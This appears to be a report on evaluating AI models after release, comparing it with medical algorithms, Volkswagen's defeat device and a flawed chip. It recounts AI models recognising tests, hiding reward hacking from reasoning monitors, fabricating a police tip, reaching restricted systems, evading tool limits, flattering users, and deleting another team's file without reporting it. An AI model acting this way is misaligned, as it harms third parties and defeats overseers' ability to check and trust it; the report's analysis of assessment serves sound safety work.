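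peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tasks in a honeypot benchmark, yet it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. An assessor who used only deliberate traps could have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

Growing awareness also weakens older arguments for safety. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists its models' limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation as one reason for confidence that deception had not distorted the audit. That argument needs fresh evidence for each new model.

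### Tests built from real use

Assessors can respond by making tests harder to recognise. In March 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Connor Kissane, Monte MacDiarmid and Fabien Roger gave Petri's auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The realism win rate, which is how often an audit transcript is judged more realistic than a genuine one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on average. It would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

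The models' cheating rate did not change significantly. Perhaps the models behave much the same whether or not a test looks real, which would be good news for assessors. But the audits were still easy to distinguish from real use, so the experiment cannot show how the models would behave in a test they could not recognise. Slater and colleagues found that a real codebase sharply reduced cheating for one pair of auditor and target, which suggests that realism can matter.

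Records of real use are also limited because they contain plenty of ordinary coding but few occasions when a model could do serious damage. An assessor still has to invent the dangerous part of a test, which is the part the models recognised in the UK study.

### When the measure improves and the model does not

Assessors who read a model's written reasoning assume that it reveals something about what the model is doing. A training accident at Google shows how this assumption can stop being true. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

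Models in training sometimes reward hack, meaning they take a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

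If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise was a rise in their number, it would take 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would think it was cheating less, although it was cheating more.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* paper had reported the same effect in 2025. When training put too much pressure on the written reasoning, models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

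Anthropic had a similar accident. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the code that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning cases, and that the company was unsure how much this mattered. An assessor with only the finished checkpoint could not discover this. The developer has to disclose it, since it affects how much the assessor can trust a clean record of reasoning.

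Google noticed the problem in its own run because it also examined the solutions. A certificate for a model that writes out its reasoning should likewise be based partly on what the model did, especially if the model is good at controlling what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more such control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

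### Whether the assessors tested the released model

An assessment can be faultless and still describe a different model from the one released. The UK institute tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5, and the developer could have trained the model further before releasing it. The snapshot was unavailable for one comparison of test recognition, so the institute used the released version instead. The two versions gave very similar results on other measures of recognition, which is reassuring on that point but doesn't show whether they refused or sabotaged research equally often.

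Safeguards can also obscure which model an assessor has tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outsiders' attempts to test Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a filter sent suspicious prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The same prompts produced a refusal when sent through the developer API.

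An assessor may also test a model without its final safeguards. This is the right way to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it is weak evidence about the whole product, as is the Opus 5.5 result without production safeguards. For Fable 5, the whole product also included an older model.

If a model's weights are open, anyone can check that their copy is the model that was assessed. The assessor publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file, and users compare it with the hash of their own copy. In practice, two different files will not have the same hash. A developer that keeps its weights secret needs a more elaborate method.

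1. Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment $C = \mathrm{Com}(\theta, s)$, calculated from the weights $\theta$ and a secret random number $s$. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer cannot later claim that it stands for different ones.
2. During the audit, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each result. This is a proof that the result came from the weights behind $C$, and it does not reveal them.
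3. After release, the developer supplies the same kind of proof for answers to users, or for a sample that an inspector chooses.

Without the third step, the commitment would identify the audited model but would not show that customers were using it. The developer would have to commit separately to the filters, the system prompt and the rules for switching between models.

A proof of a model's identity does not show that the model performs well. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined systems that use such proofs to certify properties like accuracy and fairness. Many of these systems certify a model's behaviour only on one fixed set of audit data. By designing the training data to exploit this, a dishonest provider could obtain a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh examples from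 the same distribution.

Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions of security and a protocol that meets them. The general remedy for this kind of cheating is to make the provider commit to the model before anyone chooses the test data. The rule of three can then apply, provided its other assumptions hold. A hidden backdoor or a tendency to behave better in tests would still be in the committed weights, and the proofs would correctly show that users were getting those weights.

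### The evaluation gap and the timing of tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they are in practice. It gives several reasons for the gap. Test questions can end up in training data, simplified tasks leave out the complications of real work, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. As a result, tests can make a model look more useful or less dangerous than it is.

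Developers' estimates of risk can change for reasons other than the results of their planned tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer may use a powerful model internally long before the public can, and that someone could steal the weights in the meantime. Tests shortly before a launch come too late to prevent harm from internal use or theft. METR therefore wants developers to test models during development and to disclose more about the models they use internally.

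The UK study simulated a model working inside the company that made it. If Opus 4.5 had been inclined to sabotage safety research, it could have started before its release, while the institute was still testing the snapshot.

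## Faults found in language models after release

Public records describe some of the cases where a released model did not behave as its assessors expected. How quickly people noticed a fault depended largely on how common it was and whether anyone was looking at the output.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept updating it under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year, each with new post-training and therefore a new checkpoint. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

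The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

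None of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

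A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also used those ratings to measure success. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings would have both trained the model to flatter and improved its test results. In the bound $3/(sn)$, the share $s$ of failures that the grader notices was close to zero for sycophancy, so the bound would have stayed high even with many more users.

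OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. If so, testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the fault, because only the combined model had it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so the company could find it with little searching.

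OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he believed were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and suggested that the earlier wording could have caused the flattery. The comparison doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI's Sunday change would have made the prompts differ even if the fault was entirely in the weights.

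Because OpenAI had kept a frozen checkpoint of the previous version, it could restore that version without any training, and it already knew how it behaved with the same users. If the company had let one set of weights change continuously and saved no copies, it would have had to train the fault away and then find out what else the training had changed. The rollback also meant that users lost any real improvements in the update and got back any flaws in the older version.

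One of OpenAI's observations also applies to that older version. The company said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. An evaluation designed before this shift in use would be weak evidence about how a model gives such advice, even if the model's weights never changed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

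### Server faults with unchanged models

In the summer of 2025, the quality of Claude's answers fell although Anthropic had not released a new model. Faults in the software and machines that run the models made some servers calculate answers incorrectly for several weeks. A certificate for a checkpoint holds only if the servers calculate the checkpoint's answers correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4 had been on sale since May when a bug began to affect a small percentage of its requests on 5 August. The bug lasted until 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August, according to the company's status page, quoted in Willison (2025). A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the older Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three failures: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken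 code in some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often.

Users complained about Claude's performance before Anthropic found the three infrastructure bugs responsible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems initially looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them internally. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had found the causes and put a fix in place for each by 12 September, and Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

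A fault in a small percentage of answers could pass for normal variation. In an invented example, a bug spoils one answer in 100, and the company tests the live service with 500 new questions every day. Without the bug, the model would get 80% of them right. Even if every spoiled answer is wrong, the expected score falls only to 79.2%, while chance alone typically moves the daily score by about 1.8 percentage points. The company would need to ask about 10,000 questions a day for that drop to be twice the typical chance variation.

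Fixed weights make this kind of fault easier to diagnose. If a frozen model's score on comparable questions falls and stays down, the cause must lie outside the weights, in the servers, the settings or the system prompt. If the model learned in use, engineers would also have to consider whether it had learned something harmful.

Repeating the original evaluation on a separate machine that worked correctly would not have found the bugs. Finding them would have required testing the live service on all three hardware platforms that Anthropic used to run Claude. The repair was also simpler than OpenAI's, because Anthropic corrected the servers and did not need to change the models.

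### Haiku 4.5 and the police tip line

Users could see the faults in GPT-4o and in Claude's servers. In July 2026 a released model misbehaved in an automated test that apparently nobody was watching, and the company took more than two months to find out.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, in October 2025. In the system card, it reported tests of the model's safeguards, safety when working autonomously, broader alignment, tendency to reward hack and potential for misuse in weapons development. The company left out the full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests. Nine months after the release, Anthropic was using the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a made-up tip through the form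 for witnesses.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms in general. That gap explains why the model used the form but not why it made up evidence, and a careful person with the same instructions would not have submitted anything.

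Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. The police learned of it only when the company told them, on 7 October according to the dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

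The harm was small because a spam filter happened to limit it. The company's tests before release and its instructions to the model had not prevented it.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the incident with other cases. In some of these, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

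The company notified the agencies, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It also said that it was modifying its training. Cutting off the internet lowers $h$, the chance that a flawed response does harm, but does not change $q$, the chance of the flawed response. New training can lower $q$ in later models, but anyone still using the original Haiku 4.5 checkpoint is using a model with the old tendency.

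If the test used the weights that Anthropic sells, that tendency was presumably there from the start, and customers had been using a model with it for nine months. The October report covers the company's own evaluations and internal use, so it can't show whether Haiku 4.5 had also submitted false information on a customer's behalf.

### How a search of the logs can miss a case

Anthropic found the October cases through a review of model activity that it had begun in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). More serious incidents had turned up in the logs earlier that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find them all, even though the company had the records.

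In four cybersecurity evaluations, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search for such cases had three stages.

1. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July.
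2. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.
3. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

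The fourth incident had therefore been in the logs for about seven months. The first scan missed it because the company misjudged which transcripts to include, so a better judge of misbehaviour reading the same transcripts would have missed it too. The final scan was far broader, but its conclusion covered only serious incidents. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing that conclusion.

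### Gray Swan's tests of released models

Gray Swan, a security start-up, looks for faults in released models by giving them all the same tests. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company tests each new release and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file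 that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer models had lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

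Each of these models had a developer who judged it fit to release. A buyer who knew only that would not know whether the model cheated in about one run in 125 or in five runs out of eight. Where the rate was high, the developer may have missed the cheating, or may have measured it and judged it acceptable. A reader can't tell from the tracker which of these happened.

Small differences between models' cheating rates in Gray Swan's test deserve little weight. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 1.1%, but their order could easily reverse in another set of scenarios. Repeating a scenario five times adds little information about other scenarios, as with prompts generated from a few templates, so the evidence may be closer to 25 tests than to 125 or more. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence.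 Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so the rates don't measure how often the models cheat in deployment. Rates can vary widely by task; Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far more often on peralice's artificial task than in these scenarios.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to explain this way, and it is the tracker's most useful result. The tracker can give a rate because, unlike a report of a single incident, it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. It has a separate benchmark for sycophancy, a trait OpenAI had no release test for in April 2025.

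### What the records leave out

The table compares the four cases. For the server faults, it gives the age of Sonnet 4 when the first bug began.

| Case | Earlier tests | Age of the model | Time before discovery | Who found it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Ability, misuse, user approval | New | About two days | Users and OpenAI | New system prompt, then the previous checkpoint |
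| Claude server faults, 2025 | Tests of the models, before the bugs existed | Over two months | Up to a month | Users, then Anthropic | Server repairs |
| Haiku 4.5's false tip, 2026 | Autonomous work, alignment, misuse | Nine months | 72 days | Anthropic, in its logs | No live internet in internal tests, changes to training |
| Cheating in Gray Swan's tests, 2026 | Varied by developer | About two weeks for the newest | Unknown | Gray Swan | Published rates |

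Neither two days nor 72 days can be taken as typical, because a fault enters the record only if someone notices it and makes it public. Suppose released models have $K$ serious faults, someone notices each with probability $u$, and a noticed fault becomes public with probability $v$. The expected number on record is then $Kuv$. Four known faults would fit a true total of eight if $uv$ were one half, or 400 if it were one in a hundred. Nobody knows $u$ or $v$, so incident records don't give the rate of missed faults.

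Leaving out the faults that nobody has found yet makes detection look faster than it is, because those faults take the longest to find. Differences in disclosure also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic accounts for two of the four cases here, and it publishes reports on its models' misbehaviour between releases. A company with the same models that published nothing would have fewer recorded faults.

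Two searches of the same logs can sometimes indicate how much is missing, by a method that biologists use to count animals. If the first search finds $n_1$ faults, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat K = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins, and its widest scan found four, including those three. The estimated total is $3 \times 4 / 3 = 4$, which would mean that none remain. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Anthropic ran both scans to look for the same kind of incident, and a fault that neither scan could detect would not affect the estimate.

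Automated reviewers can miss faults even when they read every transcript. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model as a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its evaluations, and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. The institute treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Checking against known examples can show how often a monitor misses the kinds of cheating that people already recognise, but not how often it misses kinds that people missed too.

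## Faults found in approved medical algorithms, cars and security chips

Language models have been on sale for only a few years, and public knowledge of their faults depends heavily on what developers disclose. Regulators in other fields have approved fixed designs for decades. They know how many products they approved, and the law often requires manufacturers to report faults. Medical algorithms are the closest comparison, since many are also trained models that stay the same after approval.

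### What the FDA means by a locked algorithm

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. The definition covers anything from a lookup table to a complex classifier. An adaptive algorithm learns from use, so it may later give a different result for the same input. The AI products the agency had authorised by then typically had locked algorithms.

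A frozen language model doesn't quite fit this definition, because its answers to the same input can vary, but locking serves the same purpose as freezing. A manufacturer may still retrain a locked algorithm and release a new version. The new version generally needs another FDA review if it significantly affects performance or safety, alters the intended use or involves a major change to the algorithm.

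Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it does not have to run a prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. Many devices therefore go on sale with little or no clinical testing.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. The manufacturer can sometimes correct a recalled product on site instead of removing it from the hospital.

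Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure could be misleading, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for the difference in age by estimating the share of devices that would still have no recall after a given time, which was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two, and about 0.9% a year in the two after that.

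So the risk seems to fall as devices age. We would expect this if many of the faults were present at clearance and were discovered once hospitals began using the devices. Closer attention to new products could produce the same pattern.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. In the same study, devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people are in a position to notice a fault. This second result is a reason for caution about concluding that validation prevents faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's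 numbers.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
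| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high without a study as with one, but much of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Where the information was missing, the risk at any given time was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above one.

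Recall rates are also a less reliable measure of faults in trained models than they seem. In the same data, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 85 of the recalls to software. But the software faults included delays in hardware start-up and missing scans, and some of the other recalls were for weak batteries or faulty locks. Any of these faults could occur in a device whose trained model works correctly.

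A model can also perform badly for years without a recall. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), the literature contains no reliable estimate of how often medical AI harms patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, sells a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record about every 15 minutes. The first version was a statistical formula with fixed coefficients, which Epic fitted to data from three healthcare organisations.

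The model had no FDA clearance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that it did not need FDA review and that no formal system monitored its performance at different hospitals. As with most language models, the evidence for approval came mainly from the developer, Epic, which reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to examine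 eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the hospital had not calibrated the model for its own patients and that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. The second point is true and explains much of the gap between their results. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the company had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, then measured how well the model did that. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one in official health statistics and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

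*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by calculating the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time with fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
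| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a blood test, the model could use that order to raise its score. Before that, when a warning would have been most useful, the score contained almost no information. Some of the drop in AUC could be due to the shorter records available at that stage, but either way the model seems unlikely to benefit a hospital.

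OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because users' ratings served both to train the model and to judge it. In both cases, a larger test of the same kind would have made the result more precise without correcting it.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This suggests that Epic had largely repaired the main fault. But false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

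The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the hospitals in the same comparison. Its coefficients were fixed, so the variation must have come from differences in the patients and in how each hospital treated them and recorded their data. A single accuracy figure on a certificate would have been wrong for most of these hospitals.

In August 2025, almost three years after the second version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. By then the FDA had clarified that it regards software that calculates this kind of risk score as a medical device. It had also authorised a sepsis tool from a different company in April 2024, the first time it had authorised one, as MedTech Dive reported.

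### A fault at approval or a later decline

When a locked algorithm performs badly in use, the remedy depends on whether it was bad from the start or the conditions it is used in have changed.

Let $x$ be a patient's record, $D_t(x)$ the share of patients with that record at time $t$, and $e_t(x)$ the chance that the algorithm's result for them is wrong. The overall error rate is $R_t = \sum_x D_t(x)\,e_t(x)$, which we can split into three parts:

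$$R_t = R_0 + \sum_x \left[D_t(x)-D_0(x)\right]e_0(x) + \sum_x D_t(x)\left[e_t(x)-e_0(x)\right]$$

The first part is the error rate at approval. The second is the effect of a change in the mix of patients. The third is the effect of a change in what a record means, which can happen when doctors change their habits. For example, if a hospital starts ordering a certain blood test for everyone, the order is no longer a sign that a doctor is worried, but the locked algorithm still counts it as one.

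Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and that a fifth of patients are older. Its overall error rate at approval is 14%. If the share of older patients later rises to half, the overall rate becomes 20%. If a new way of recording symptoms then raises the error rate for older patients to 40%, the overall rate reaches 25%. Someone who discovered this years later might attribute the whole 25% to changes since approval, although 14 percentage points were there from the start.

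The fault in Epic's first version belongs in $R_0$. The Michigan data begin in 2018, which Wong, Currey and colleagues give as the year of the model's release. The fault came from how Epic had defined the model's target and chosen its inputs, so the model would have had it even if patients and hospitals had never changed.

Evidence on whether models get worse over time is mixed. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance fell over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. It warns that this does not mean 91% of medical tools will get worse, and describes decline as possible, not inevitable. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on records from early 2023 and then left it unchanged.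 They checked its accuracy every week from March to August 2024, over 198,494 encounters, and detected no decline. This is reassuring about the first year or so, but hospitals may keep a model much longer.

Doctors in that study could not see the scores. When doctors can see them, the model may change the data used to judge it. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and common definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of the disease. The alert then looks correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, though they found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived.

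### Volkswagen's cars

The sepsis model's test was misleading by accident, but Volkswagen's engineers designed diesel cars to mislead the official emissions test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how they did it. In 2006 they began work on a diesel engine for the American market, but found they could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a pollutant, with a car that enough people would buy. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. The engineers wrote software that recognised this pattern and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

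The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. They could have passed the official test any number of times, because it measured only how they behaved when their software detected that they were being tested.

A small road test exposed the excess emissions of Volkswagen diesels. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The award was only about 69,000 dollars, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The tests covered various routes in California (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014), and one car also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and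 WVU Today (2015) reported that one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

The researchers also had two of the three cars tested in the California regulator's laboratory. High emissions on the road could have had an innocent cause, such as steep hills, but a large gap between the laboratory and road results for the same car was much harder to explain. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's staff gave regulators false technical explanations for the gap. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's formal notice to 18 September 2015, more than six years after the first of the cars went on sale. Regulators were still approving repairs for some models in July 2018.

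A software update made the fault worse. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that running in test mode for too long was damaging parts of the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. The update also used the angle of the steering wheel to help detect tests. Volkswagen installed it in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

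A language model that recognises tests poses a similar problem to a car that does. An assessor can check for it in a similar way, by comparing the model's behaviour in a recognisable test with its behaviour in conditions it cannot tell from real use. But a language model can learn to recognise tests in training without anyone programming or intending it, so there may be no engineer to question and no incriminating document to find. Misbehaviour is also harder to measure in a language model. Portable equipment can measure the pollutants a car emits on any road, while an assessor of a language model has to decide what counts as misbehaviour in each new situation.

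### A weak key in certified chips

ROCA was an unintentional flaw in products that had passed demanding security evaluations. The chip in an identity card holds a secret key that lets the owner log in to services and sign documents. In the common RSA system, the secret consists of two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$. Their product $N$ is public, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out $p$ and $q$ from it.

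Software from the German chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut to find primes quickly. Every prime it produced had the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is the product of many small primes, and only $k$ and $a$ vary. This leaves far fewer possibilities than a free choice of primes. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed how to use the pattern to recover the secret from $N$. For keys of 2,048 bits, a standard length, they estimated that this would take at most about 141 years on one processor core. An attacker who rented 1,000 cores could finish in under two months.

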